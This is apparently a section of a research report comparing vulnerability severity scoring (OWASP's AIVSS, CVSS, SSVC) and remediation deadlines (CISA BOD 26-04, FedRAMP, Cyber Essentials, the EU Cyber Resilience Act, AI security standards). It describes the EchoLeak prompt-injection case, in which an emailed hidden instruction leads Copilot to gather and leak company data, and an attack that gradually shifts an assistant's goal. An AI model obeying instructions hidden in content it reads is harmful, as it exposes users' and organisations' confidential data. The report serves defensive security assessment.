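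Let *C* be the CVSS score and *F* the sum of the ten factors. The threat multiplier *T* is 1.00 if attackers already use the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists, and 0.50 if neither is known. The mitigation factor *M* is 1.00 for weak or absent mitigation, 0.83 for partial mitigation and 0.67 for strong mitigation. The calculation has two steps:

*uplift = (10 − C) × (F/10) × T*

*AIVSS = (C + uplift) × M*

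The first step subtracts the CVSS score from 10 and adds part of the difference to the score, depending on the agent's abilities. The scorer rounds the final result to one decimal place and rates it using the CVSS severity bands, where "high" starts at 7.0 and "critical" at 9.0.

One of OWASP's examples is an attacker who gradually shifts the goal of an online assistant over a long conversation, until it gives inaccurate answers. The flaw has a CVSS score of only 2.1. OWASP gives 1 each to language, context, non-determinism, opacity, persistence and self-modification, 0.5 to autonomy and 0 to the rest, so *F* is 6.5. With a working demonstration and no mitigation, the score is:

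1. Distance to 10: 10 − 2.1 = 7.9
2. Uplift: 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98
3. Total: 2.1 + 4.98 = 7.08
4. Mitigation and rounding: 7.08 × 1.00 = 7.1, which is "high"

More than two-thirds of this score comes from the agent's abilities. In such cases, OWASP advises owners to restrict the agent, for example by shortening its memory or requiring human approval, rather than focus on the underlying flaw. This advice suits a model-level flaw that nobody can patch, and the list of factors shows which restrictions would lower the score.

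The formula does not use the attack's success rate, so an injection that works 90% of the time gets the same score as one that works 0.1% of the time on the same agent, even though OWASP writes that agents require a shift from "exploitability" to "probability". The non-determinism factor measures how much the agent's behaviour varies, and more variation always raises the score, even if it makes an attack less reliable.

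AIVSS may also do little to rank flaws within one agent. Many of its factors, such as memory and logging, describe the agent, so they are much the same for all its flaws. If *F*, *T* and *M* are equal, flaws rank in the same order under AIVSS as under CVSS, apart from ties caused by rounding. The scores also move closer together. With *F* at 6.5 and *T* at 0.97, CVSS scores of 5.0 and 9.0 become 8.2 and 9.6. AIVSS is more useful for comparing flaws in agents with very different powers.

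AIVSS multiplies a flaw's score by a mitigation factor, which is 0.83 for partial mitigation. Partial mitigation includes controls that nobody has tested under realistic attack, so a company that installs an untested filter lowers its maximum score from 10 to 8.3 and can no longer have a critical flaw. With strong mitigation the maximum is 6.7, or "medium". A team should therefore also record the score without mitigation, and claim a reduction only for controls it has attacked itself.

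OWASP intends SSVC's decision tables to complement the AIVSS score. AIVSS would give a severity band, and the tables would match that band to an action suited to the organisation. The tables for agents are still a draft, so for now each team has to decide how to respond to a score of 9.2.

### How the formula changed

An early proposal, *Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Scoring System AIVSS*, gave weights of 0.25 to basic metrics, 0.45 to AI-specific ones and 0.30 to impact. By version 0.5 in 2025, OWASP had adopted a plain average of the CVSS score and the sum of ten factors:

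*AIVSS 0.5 = ((C + F) / 2) × T*

OWASP defended giving the flaw and the agent equal weight as simple and transparent, and as a statement that both matter equally. Under this formula, an agent with few powers lowered the score of a serious flaw. Version 0.8 can only raise the CVSS score, unless the owner claims mitigation. It also replaces one factor, goal-driven planning, with reliance on ordinary language.

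All ten of OWASP's example scenarios appear in both versions, and nine have the same CVSS score in each. The table below compares two of the nine. In the supply-chain scenario, an attacker adds malicious code to a library that agents use and takes over the computer when the agent starts. The fourth column applies the new formula to the old factor sums, which separates the effect of the formula from that of the new ratings.

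| Scenario | CVSS | Version 0.5 | New formula, old factors | Version 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious library | 9.3 | 5.0 | 9.4 | 9.7 |
| Gradual change of goal | 2.1 | 3.0 | 5.2 | 7.1 |

Nearly all the increase for the malicious library comes from the new formula. In version 0.5, OWASP thought the agent's low factor sum should moderate the high CVSS score, because the agent was merely the victim of a conventional attack. Total control of a computer is serious whether or not an agent runs on it, so this was a poor result, and version 0.8 corrects it. For the change of goal, almost half the increase comes from OWASP re-rating much the same scenario, which raised *F* from 4.0 to 6.5.

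The new scores are also less useful for sorting. In version 0.5, OWASP rated four of its ten examples high, five medium and one low. In version 0.8, it rates seven critical and three high. OWASP tells users to treat scores within the same band as equivalent, so the seven critical examples all rank equally.

### EchoLeak under three schemes

Aim Security discovered EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker sends an employee an email containing hidden instructions. When Copilot later retrieves the email as background for a question, it follows the instructions, collects other company data and encodes it in an outgoing request that the attacker can observe. The employee does not need to click anything. Field Effect's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and that customers had nothing to install.

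The CVE record, CVE-2025-32711, followed in June. According to GCVE (2025), Microsoft gave it a CVSS 3.1 score of 9.3 and NIST gave it 7.5. Both agreed that the attack was easy, worked over a network and could expose a great deal of confidential data. Microsoft also judged that the harm extended beyond the vulnerable component and that there was a low loss of integrity, while NIST recorded neither. The 1.8-point gap therefore comes largely from where each scorer drew the boundary of Copilot, which is hard to draw for an assistant built to search other systems.

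EchoLeak is critical under Microsoft's own table because it lets an attacker steal a user's data without the user clicking anything. The table and CVSS can give the same flaw different labels, even when Microsoft uses both. STAR Labs' *Microsoft 365 Copilot's Business Chat* (2025) lists another Copilot flaw, CVE-2025-53787, with a Microsoft severity of "critical" and a CVSS score of 7.5, which is "high" on the CVSS scale.

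AIVSS requires a CVSS 4.0 score, and the EchoLeak record has none. Translating NIST's assessment into version 4.0, with a high loss of confidentiality in Copilot alone, gives a score of 8.7. Adding a high loss of confidentiality in other systems, which is closer to Microsoft's assessment, raises it to 9.2.

The agent factors are also open to judgement. A lenient scorer could give Copilot 0.5 each for language, context, non-determinism, opacity and persistence, for a total of 2.5. A stricter scorer could give 1 each for language, context and non-determinism, and 0.5 each for autonomy, tools, opacity, persistence and identity, for a total of 5.5. With the multiplier for a working demonstration and no credit for mitigation, the results are:

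| CVSS 4.0 score | Lenient factors (2.5) | Strict factors (5.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 8.7 | 9.0 | 9.4 |
| 9.2 | 9.4 | 9.6 |

All four results are critical, so AIVSS matches Microsoft's table here despite the uncertain inputs. If the scorer counted an untested filter as partial mitigation, all four would fall to "high". The tools factor also has a weakness, because it gives 0 to an agent that can only read, even though EchoLeak mainly needed an agent that could read company data and a way to send that data out.

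These schemes would give the same results even if the email worked only once in a thousand attempts, although Microsoft might adjust its rating for ease of exploitation. CISA's SSVC answers better reflect the scale of a threat, because they include whether an attacker can automate the attack. For EchoLeak, CISA judged that an attacker could, and it recorded total technical impact and no known exploitation.

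Public scores are also a poor guide to what a customer should do about a flaw in a hosted service. GCVE shows an EPSS score of 7.17% for EchoLeak on 16 November 2026, higher than about 94% of CVEs, although Microsoft had fixed it 18 months earlier. A Copilot customer who sorted CVEs by EPSS would rank EchoLeak well above the PyTorch flaw but have nothing to fix. EchoLeak is more useful as an example to a company building its own assistant, because the company can check whether the same system handles strangers' emails, private files and outgoing requests.

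### Harmful content and agent skills

Intigriti, which runs bug bounties, rates two groups of findings differently. It uses CVSS for findings such as a prompt injection that makes a shop's chatbot reveal another shopper's order. For harmful output, it agrees a severity table with each customer. Barlow, who writes for the company, lists four criteria: the harm category, the audience, the real-world exposure and the customer's worst case. Hateful language in marketing for a children's book would rank far above the same words on an internal page.

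This includes harmful content in the ranking, unlike Microsoft's table. Barlow also wants rewards to reflect how repeatable a finding is, so an attack's success rate can count towards them. But a bank and a games company may mean different things by "critical", and neither table helps a model developer compare reports from both. Intigriti sells the service, and Barlow provides no data on whether different analysts using the same table reach the same rating.

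*SkillVetBench* (2026) tests a different approach, in which an AI model scores agent skills, the add-ons that give an agent new abilities. The model rates each skill from 0 to 3 on five dimensions. Skills that exposed data had an average CVSS 4.0 score of only 1.84, and supply-chain risks averaged 2.30, yet the model labelled both groups suspicious. According to the paper, the results differ because a static score cannot represent dangers in a skill's instructions or in software the skill fetches later.

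The result supports reading a skill's instructions as well as its code. It is weaker evidence against CVSS, because CVSS gave EchoLeak, which was also a data leak, at least 7.5. Harmless skills scored 0 under CVSS but averaged up to 1.00 on one of the judge's dimensions, where every harmful category averaged at least 1.80. A team using such a judge would need to set its threshold between 1.00 and 1.80 and check how many individual skills it misclassifies.

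### Whether anyone has tested the weights

Critics can object that OWASP chose the numbers in AIVSS without showing that they predict harm. Each factor counts equally, so the ability to control a water plant's pumps adds no more to the score than memory that lasts between sessions. The multipliers of 0.97 and 0.67 also come from judgement. CVSS rests on expert opinion too, but Mell and colleagues tested how well an earlier version of its equation reproduced that opinion. OWASP reports no such test for AIVSS.

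The framework reports a December 2025 survey of its contributors, which it calls an external validation signal. Respondents ranked access-control violations as the most severe of ten agent risks, followed closely by unsafe interaction with critical systems and manipulation of the agent's goals. In the worked examples, however, goal manipulation has the lowest score of the ten, at 7.1, while cascading failures, which respondents ranked near the bottom, score 9.4. Part of the mismatch arises because each example describes one scenario, and the one for goal manipulation is mild. Even so, the survey does not validate the formula, and it is not external, because the respondents helped to write the framework.

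OWASP also found that the average rankings covered only 31% of the possible range, and took this as support for combining many factors. The narrow range could equally mean that respondents disagreed, since opposing answers cancel out in an average.

The arithmetic in OWASP's formula is open to question. The formula subtracts a CVSS score from 10 and multiplies the remainder, which makes sense only if equal gaps between scores represent equal differences in harm. Yet OWASP accepts that its own scores are not evenly spaced and tells users not to average them across findings. *AIVSS Maturity and Prioritization*, a tool that uses the ten factors, treats CVSS scores as ranked labels, because a rise from 2.0 to 5.0 does not represent the same increase in harm as a rise from 4.0 to 7.0. The tool therefore sorts flaws into groups and avoids arithmetic on the scores.

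OWASP replies that the system is unfinished. It calls the 0.67 floor provisional and says it will adjust the value as organisations report how well their mitigations work. It wants readers to use the severity bands, ignore small differences in score, and treat the score as one of many inputs to a decision. In version 0.5 it defended the three-point scale as a practical way to help different assessors reach the same answer.

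This is a reasonable defence of publishing a draft, but not of relying on the bands. The same untested weights decide which flaws cross from high to critical, so a company that attaches deadlines to bands would be basing its deadlines on those weights. OWASP could repeat Mell and colleagues' test by asking experts outside the project to compare pairs of agent flaws, then checking whether the scores give the same order. Comparing scores with the damage from real incidents would provide stronger evidence, but would need many more recorded incidents.

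Until then, a team can test how much the weights affect its own list by scoring each flaw with lenient and strict factors, and with and without credit for mitigation, as in the EchoLeak example. If a flaw's severity band changes, the team should rank it by what an attacker could achieve and how likely the attack is to succeed over a realistic number of attempts.

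## Deadlines in general information security

BOD 26-04 sets a deadline of three days for fixing the PyTorch flaw on a public service and 60 days on an internal server. To meet either deadline, a team needs to know when the period starts and what counts as a fix.

### The choices in any deadline rule

A deadline for fixing a flaw can run from the day a supplier releases a patch, a scanner finds the flaw on a machine, an analyst finishes assessing it, or somebody reports that attackers are using it. Suppose a supplier releases a patch on 1 March and a company's monthly scan finds an unpatched server on 20 March. Under a 14-day rule, the company is already five days late if the deadline runs from release, but has until 3 April if it runs from detection. A deadline that runs from detection is easier to meet, but it favours companies that scan less often, because the 14 days don't start until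 the flaw is found.

Under a strict rule, only remediation meets the deadline. A more lenient rule also accepts mitigation, so a company can block the attack immediately and take longer to test the patch. The faulty code may then stay in place for years and become exploitable again when somebody removes the firewall rule that blocked the attack.

Most rules also sort flaws into tiers by severity, evidence of attacks, how exposed the machine is, or a combination of these. A single deadline for everything is easy to audit, but it either rushes trivial fixes or leaves dangerous flaws unfixed for too long.

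The last choice is what happens when an organisation misses the deadline. It may have to write an explanation or pay a fine, or it may lose a certificate. A busy team will tend to work first on the deadlines with the worst penalties, so a short deadline with no penalty may achieve less than a longer one with a fine.

### BOD 19-02 and BOD 22-01

Binding operational directives such as BOD 26-04 apply to US federal civilian agencies, but not to national security systems or certain military and intelligence systems.

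A 2015 directive gave US government agencies 30 days to fix critical flaws on internet-facing systems, counted from the publication of a weekly scan report, according to iTnews' *Tightened vulnerability remediation deadlines for US govt agencies*. CISA's *BOD 19-02* replaced it in 2019, allowing 15 calendar days for critical flaws and 30 for high-severity ones, counted from first detection. For a critical flaw detected just after a weekly report went out, the change could cut the time available from about 37 days to 15.

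When an agency missed a deadline, CISA sent it a partly completed plan listing every overdue flaw. The agency had three working days to return the plan with the obstacles to each fix, any interim mitigation and an expected completion date.

BOD 19-02 sorted flaws by severity, regardless of whether anyone was attacking them. In 2021, CISA's *BOD 22-01* introduced the KEV catalogue and sorted flaws by whether they were being exploited instead. Agencies had two weeks to fix a listed flaw, or six months if its CVE identifier dated from before 2021. They had to report their progress, but CISA did not penalise those that missed the deadlines, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

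CISA sometimes set much shorter deadlines. The security firm runZero, whose head of research used to run the KEV section at CISA, counted 31 catalogue entries with a three-day deadline by the day BOD 26-04 appeared. It found the reasons for the earlier short deadlines "a little mysterious". An agency could see that one flaw was more urgent than another, but it had no published rule for predicting the next deadline or applying the same reasoning to a flaw outside the catalogue.

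### The 16 combinations in BOD 26-04

BOD 26-04 revoked both earlier directives, as ExecutiveGov reported, and combined their approaches. An agency finds each deadline by answering the directive's four yes-or-no questions on public exposure, KEV status, automation and the control an attacker gains.

The table below shows all 16 combinations, following the decision table that CERT/CC publishes. "Triage" means that the agency must also check whether attackers have already compromised the asset.

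| In KEV | Automatable | Control gained | Publicly exposed | Not publicly exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days and triage | 3 days and triage |
| Yes | Yes | Partial | 3 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Total | 3 days and triage | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Partial | 14 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 3 days | 60 days |
| No | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 60 days |
| No | No | Total | 14 days | Next upgrade |
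| No | No | Partial | 60 days | Next upgrade |

Five combinations require a fix within three days, and three of those also require triage. Six combinations allow 14 days, three allow 60, and two let the fix wait until the asset's next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild. No flaw in the KEV catalogue gets more than 14 days, even on a machine that outsiders cannot reach.

Taking an asset off the internet lengthens the deadline in six of the eight rows. One exception is a KEV flaw that attackers can automate and use to take total control, which keeps its three-day deadline and its triage. This makes sense because an attacker may have got in before the agency disconnected the machine, and an attacker already inside the network could use an automated attack to spread quickly.

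For most other flaws, CISA deliberately put exposed machines first. Help Net Security's *CISA orders federal agencies to "patch smarter"* reports that the agency did so because intruders inside a network rely mainly on stolen passwords and poor configuration, not on flaws in products. Patching internal servers faster would do little to stop those methods, so CISA recommends other measures for these servers, such as dividing the network into segments and using login methods that resist phishing.

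Some published summaries misstate the deadlines. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* ties the deadline to how many of the four criteria a flaw meets. But a flaw that meets only the KEV and exposure criteria has a deadline of 14 days, while one that meets only the automation and total-control criteria has 60. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) gives three days with triage for every KEV flaw that yields total control, but the table allows 14 days without triage if the machine is not exposed and attackers cannot automate the attack.

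Qualys' *How to Meet a 3-Day Remediation SLA* (2026) makes a more dangerous error by limiting the three-day deadline to flaws that are both publicly exposed and known to be exploited. A team that followed this would allow too much time to fix the PyTorch flaw on a public service, because the flaw was not in the KEV catalogue. Netzer's *Understanding and Navigating the Requirements of CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) reproduces all 16 rows correctly.

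The short deadlines apply to few flaws. CyberScoop reported that at one large agency CISA studied, 1% of vulnerabilities fell into the three-day tiers and 60% could wait for an upgrade. Whether agencies can meet the three-day limit even for that 1% is disputed.

### Who answers the questions

According to *BOD 26-04* (2026), CISA publishes KEV status, automation and technical impact for every CVE. But Garrity writes in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA's Accelerated Remediation Timelines* that the published assessments cover only 45.8% of CVEs. Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, sells its own assessments and so benefits from the gap. If the figure is right, agencies have to judge automation and impact themselves for more than half of all CVEs, and two agencies could set different deadlines for the same flaw.

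Only the agency itself can decide whether an asset is exposed, so CISA requires agencies to continuously identify and tag every asset that outsiders can reach. Borderline cases will still cause arguments. runZero raises the case where researchers find a flaw that could make a firewall let all traffic through, but nobody has seen an attack. The servers behind the firewall are no more exposed than before, but they are less protected than the agency thought.

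### When the clock starts and stops

According to ENKVA, the clock starts when CISA adds the CVE to the catalogue or when the agency finds it on an asset, whichever comes first. According to Elastio's *Patching Is Not Remediation. CISA Just Made That Federal Policy*, it starts when the vulnerability is identified. If an agency discovers a forgotten server a month after CISA listed its flaw, the fix is already overdue under ENKVA's account, but under Elastio's the agency may still have its full three days.

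The deadlines are counted in calendar days, so one that runs over a weekend can leave little working time. According to ENKVA's list of June entries, CISA added a flaw in Oracle's PeopleSoft business software to the catalogue on Friday 12 June, with a due date of Monday 15 June.

Deadlines can also change after they are set. The deadline usually becomes shorter if CISA adds the flaw to the catalogue, and longer if the agency disconnects the machine from the internet. The agency therefore has to recalculate due dates whenever one of the four answers changes.

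The sources disagree about which actions meet the deadline. Qualys, which sells a product for protecting unpatched machines, says the directive accepts isolation, mitigation or uninstalling as remediation. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, interprets CISA's accompanying guidance to mean that agencies should normally install the patch and should contact CISA if a special case makes this very difficult. Uninstalling the software clearly removes the flaw from the machine. Isolation is less clear, because the directive treats disconnection as a change of circumstances that can move the deadline, and no new date would be needed if isolation always counted as a fix.

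Wiley Rein also points out that the guidance does not address flaws that have no patch. If such a flaw fell in a three-day tier, the agency would have to remove the product, or change one of the four answers and explain itself to CISA.

### Triage for compromise

A patch closes the route an attacker used, but it does not remove an attacker who has already come in. BOD 26-04 therefore requires triage in the three combinations where attackers are known to be using a flaw that gives total control and the machine is exposed, the attack is automatable, or both. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* sets out the timetable that CISA recommends, counted from the moment the flaw enters the catalogue:

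| Hours | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | Decide whether the flaw needs triage, and call in the response team |
| 2 to 24 | Save evidence that would disappear when the machine is switched off, then patch |
| 6 to 24 | Contain the affected systems without destroying evidence or alerting the attacker |
| 24 to 48 | Look for intruders, stolen data and movement to other machines |
| 48 to 72 | Write a report with a timeline and recommended next steps |

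The order matters because installing a patch often means restarting the machine, which erases its memory and any trace of an attacker there. A team that patches within the first hour to be safe could destroy the evidence it needs.

IANS Research's *Prep for CISA’s New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026) says that the directive itself is vague about what triage involves, and that most agencies will probably search their logs for known signs of an attack. The timetable requires much more, including captured memory and a written report, so an agency that plans only for a log search may be unprepared.

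### What happens on a miss, and from when

Agencies must report the status of KEV flaws through a dashboard that lets CISA see the security of federal systems. They remain responsible for systems that contractors or cloud providers run for them. IANS Research adds that many agencies had blocked the internet addresses CISA scans from and must now unblock them, so CISA will be better able to check exposed machines itself.

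CISA's directive required agencies to begin revising their policies at once and to update their procedures within 60 days. From 7 December 2026, they must meet the deadlines in the table.

### FedRAMP's rules for cloud providers

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) certifies cloud services for use by US agencies. It had planned to make new vulnerability rules mandatory in June 2027, but six days after BOD 26-04 appeared, it moved the date up to 7 December 2026 (FedRAMP, 2026). A provider that is not ready by then can keep its certification under a corrective action plan until 7 March 2027. After that, FedRAMP will revoke the certification of any service that does not follow the rules.

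FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) covers far more than CVEs. It classifies even an out-of-date statement in a provider's security records as a vulnerability. A prompt injection in a certified cloud assistant could therefore qualify without a CVE identifier, although CISA would not have published answers about it for BOD 26-04.

FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026) sets out three judgements that a provider must make about each flaw. It must estimate the potential impact on agencies, on a scale from N1 to N5:

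- N5: a debilitating effect on more than one agency
- N4: a debilitating effect on one agency, or a disruptive one on several
- N3: a disruptive effect on one agency
- N2: a narrow effect on one or more agencies
- N1: a minimal effect on one or more agencies

The provider must also decide whether the flaw is internet-reachable, meaning that harmful data from the internet can reach the vulnerable part even if outsiders cannot connect to it. This category is broader than public exposure. FedRAMP's example is SQL injection, where text typed into a public website ends up in a database on a private network. By the same reasoning, an assistant that reads incoming mail is internet-reachable wherever its server sits. The researcher's laptop that loads models from a public website is also internet-reachable, although BOD 26-04 treats it as unexposed.

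Finally, the provider must judge whether the flaw is likely to be exploitable in its own service. FedRAMP expects providers to answer no for most flaws that scanners report, and warns that reckless or deliberate misjudgements will count against a provider's certification. The provider must presume that attackers can automate an exploit unless it has evidence otherwise.

Services hold one of four classes of certification, from A to D, and Class D has the shortest limits. These are the limits for Classes C and D:

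| Rating | C, likely exploitable and reachable | C, likely exploitable, not reachable | C, not likely exploitable | D, likely exploitable and reachable | D, likely exploitable, not reachable | D, not likely exploitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N5 | 2 days | 4 days | 16 days | 12 hours | 1 day | 8 days |
| N4 | 4 days | 8 days | 64 days | 2 days | 8 days | 32 days |
| N3 | 16 days | 32 days | 128 days | 8 days | 16 days | 64 days |
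| N2 | 48 days | 128 days | 192 days | 24 days | 96 days | 192 days |

Providers deal with N1 flaws during routine work, with no set limit.

The limits run from the end of the evaluation, not from detection. A Class D provider should finish evaluating a flaw within two days of detecting it, so the 12-hour limit can mean two and a half days from detection. A Class C provider has five days for evaluation. At least every 14 days, it should also check systems whose configuration is likely to drift, and every three days it should check samples of similar machines. If the samples miss a serious flaw, it could go undetected for 14 days, then take five days to evaluate and two to mitigate, or 21 days in total.

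The limits are also "should" rules, so a provider can miss one without automatically breaking the rules, but it has to report the flaw as overdue and explain why. FedRAMP has explained "should" in connection with KEV flaws, where it expects providers to meet CISA's dates unless they have valid technical reasons not to. Evaluating each flaw and reporting to agencies at least monthly are "must" rules.

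A provider can meet the limit for a flaw by lowering the flaw's rating rather than removing the flaw, and the limit for the new rating then applies. For example, a Class D provider could bring a reachable, likely exploitable N5 flaw down to N4 within 12 hours by switching off the affected feature for most agencies. It would then have two days to reach N3, eight days to reach N2 and 24 days to reach N1. FedRAMP asks providers to evaluate and report each reduction, which suggests that each limit runs from a fresh evaluation. Accepting reductions gives providers a reason to contain serious flaws quickly, and it suits flaws with no patch.

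FedRAMP sets two limits on leaving a flaw partly fixed. If a provider has not fully mitigated or removed a flaw within 192 days of evaluation, or does not intend to, it must list the flaw as an accepted vulnerability and explain why. Providers should also remove KEV flaws by CISA's due dates, even if they have fully mitigated them. FedRAMP attributes that requirement to BOD 26-04, and this attribution supports Wiley Rein's narrower reading of what meets CISA's deadlines, at least for flaws that attackers already use.

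FedRAMP states that any provider following its rules will meet BOD 26-04's timelines, and that it has confirmed this with CISA. For flaws outside the KEV catalogue, however, FedRAMP's time limits can be longer than the directive's. BOD 26-04 allows three days for an exposed, automatable flaw that gives total control, but a Class C provider could spend five days evaluating it and, at N4, another four mitigating it. FedRAMP argues that a flaw does not require full remediation once a provider has mitigated it enough that it is no longer automatable or reachable. That explains why mitigation may be enough, but not how nine days would satisfy a three-day limit. FedRAMP calls its figures maximums and tells providers to work much faster.

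### The PyTorch flaw under both sets of rules

Suppose a Class C cloud provider's service uses the vulnerable version of PyTorch to load AI models uploaded by customers. CISA has judged the flaw automatable, with total impact, but has not listed it in the KEV catalogue. The provider considers the flaw likely exploitable and rates it N4 because a takeover would stop one agency's work.

| Situation | BOD 26-04 | FedRAMP, after evaluation |
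|---|---|---|
| The server that loads models is on the internet | 3 days | 4 days |
| It moves to an internal network, but a public website still passes uploads to it | 60 days | 4 days |
| The provider also stops accepting uploads from the internet | 60 days | 8 days |
| CISA then adds the flaw to the KEV catalogue | 3 days and triage | CISA's due date |

In the second row, moving the server does not stop the attack, because a stranger can still upload a malicious model and take over the server. BOD 26-04 nevertheless allows 57 more days if the agency takes "publicly exposed" to mean that the public can connect to the machine. An agency could instead argue that a server is accessible to strangers if it processes their files, and that reading would be safer for this flaw. FedRAMP's test avoids the problem by tracing the file's path.

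Once no outside file can reach the server, FedRAMP's limit rises from four days to eight for a Class C service. It would rise from eight days to 32 in Class B and from two to eight in Class D. If the provider then decided that the flaw was no longer likely to be exploitable, a Class C service would have 64 days, so the provider's judgement can matter more than the change to the network.

The provider could also keep the service running and load each model in a sealed environment with no access to other customers' data. If that reduced the potential harm to N2, the provider would meet the four-day limit and have 48 days to install PyTorch 2.6.0. BOD 26-04 has no equivalent step. Its technical impact question concerns control of the vulnerable asset, and CISA answers it once for all users of PyTorch.

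### Cyber Essentials and the Cyber Resilience Act

Cyber Essentials is a UK government-backed certificate for organisations that meet a short list of security requirements. Its rule for updates is much simpler than CISA's. An organisation must install an update within 14 days of release if it fixes a flaw that the supplier calls critical or high risk or that has a CVSS version 3 base score of 7 or more, or if the supplier gives no details of severity. An organisation that misses this deadline can fail its assessment.

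Both of the company's PyTorch machines would have 14 days under this rule, because NIST scored the flaw 9.8 and exposure doesn't affect the deadline. That is 11 days more than BOD 26-04 would give the public service and 46 days fewer than it would give the internal server. The rule suits a small firm that has no analyst to answer CISA's questions. It also gives suppliers a reason to state severity clearly, since an update counts as urgent if they don't.

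The 14 days start when the supplier releases a fix, so a flaw with no fix has no deadline. Under the scheme, a fix can be an update or another measure that the supplier approves, such as a script or a changed setting. The organisation must remove software that the supplier no longer supports or isolate it from the systems that the certificate covers.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, places duties on the manufacturers of hardware and software sold in the EU. CISA's deadlines and the Cyber Essentials rule apply instead to organisations that use products, and often depend on a supplier having already written a patch. The Act requires manufacturers to address and remediate vulnerabilities "without delay", in relation to the risks they pose, and to provide security updates throughout a support period that normally lasts at least five years. It sets no number of days for a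 fix, because correcting one line of code takes far less time than redesigning a chip.

It does set exact deadlines for reporting. When a manufacturer becomes aware that attackers are actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product, it must report to the designated national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency:

1. an early warning within 24 hours
2. a fuller notification within 72 hours, including any measures taken and any that users can take
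3. a final report within 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure becomes available.

The first two deadlines run from when the manufacturer becomes aware of the attacks, so it may have to report before it knows how to fix the flaw. The third starts running only once some remedy is available. A mitigating measure is enough, so a manufacturer cannot use the lack of a full patch to postpone the final report indefinitely.

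The reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, including to products already on the market. The duty to fix vulnerabilities applies with the rest of the Act from 11 December 2027. Until then, a manufacturer that learns of attacks on its product must report them within 24 hours, but the Act does not require it to supply a fix. Breaching either duty can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, although small firms are exempt from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline.

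## What AI security frameworks say about ranking and deadlines

BOD 26-04 and Cyber Essentials give a company a date for fixing the PyTorch flaw, but not for fixing the prompt injection in its own assistant, which has no CVE and no update to install. Among security frameworks written for AI, the main European standard and the US drafts require organisations to manage such flaws but set no order or deadline for fixing them.

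### The texts and whom they bind

ETSI, a European standards body, published *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* in December 2025 as EN 304 223. Its 13 principles cover an AI system from design to disposal. Most duties fall on developers, who create or adapt a model or system, and on system operators, who deploy one. A company that builds an assistant on a rented model is usually both, and the model's supplier is also a developer. The standard is not binding by itself, but national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards.

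Much of the ETSI standard's wording comes from the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), a voluntary code written partly as a basis for the standard. The code builds on guidelines that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in 2023 with the endorsement of 19 international partners. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* describes these as joint guidelines with CISA. The code and the standard have almost identical clauses on risk and patching, so their agreement is weak evidence that experts in general favour the approach.

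NIST has two relevant projects, both unfinished. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) applies NIST's voluntary Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The other adapts SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies use, through "overlays", which are sets of controls adjusted for particular kinds of system. NIST (2026) has issued an outline of one, for predictive AI.

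Both projects changed names this autumn. An executive order of 29 September 2026 directed federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI", according to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. Documents issued earlier keep their old titles. "SI" was already the SP 800-53 code for a family of controls, System and Information Integrity, so the "SI" in control SI-2 does not stand for super intelligence.

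The EU AI Act is law, and its security duties apply whether or not a company has adopted any framework.

| Text | Status | Ranking | Deadline for a fix | Model-level flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Standard, December 2025 | By cost and risk tolerance, with no scale | None | Covered; developers must report threats they cannot resolve |
| UK government code | Voluntary, January 2025 | The same | None | The same |
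| Cyber AI Profile, by Megas and colleagues | Preliminary draft, December 2025 | By threat, likelihood and impact, with no scale | None | Covered for identification, barely for response |
| SP 800-53, controls RA-5 and SI-2 | In use | By the organisation's own risk assessment | A blank for the organisation to fill | Not mentioned; SI-2's time limit covers only software and firmware updates |
| NIST overlay for predictive AI | Outline, January 2026 | No scale | Leaves both blanks open | Some, such as poisoning; generative AI is for a later volume |
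| EU AI Act, Articles 15 and 55 | Law | Measures must suit the risk, with no scale | None for repair; fixed periods for reporting incidents | Covered, and Article 15 names several |

RAND's security levels set a target for a whole system, so a developer aiming at level 4 still has to decide which of two flaws to fix first. OWASP's AIVSS ranks individual flaws but sets no deadlines.

### Ranking by risk tolerance

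The ETSI standard requires developers and system operators to analyse threats and manage the risks. Threat modelling should cover attacks specific to AI, including data poisoning and attempts to work out what was in the training data. The company must repeat the process when it introduces or changes a setting, so it would have to review the threat model again when connecting a new tool to the assistant.

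Under the clause closest to a ranking rule, system operators are to apply controls to the risks they have found, based on a range of considerations. The only consideration it names is the cost of the controls, "in line with their corporate risk tolerance". Suppose a bank and a small retailer run the same assistant, and testers show that a hostile email can make it forward files. The bank might block all outside addresses, while the retailer might only require staff to approve each message. Both could comply with the clause, which does not specify whether to deal with the email problem before or after a flaw in their serving software.

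Also, the risk tolerance in the standard is that of the organisation running the system. If the assistant leaks a salary file, the employees named in it bear much of the harm, but their tolerance has no separate weight in the standard.

Megas and colleagues come nearer to a method. Their draft takes the outcomes in the Cybersecurity Framework one by one and gives each a proposed priority from 1, the highest, to 3, for three purposes: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. These priorities rank an organisation's tasks, not its flaws. For securing AI systems, the entries that matter most to vulnerability management are these:

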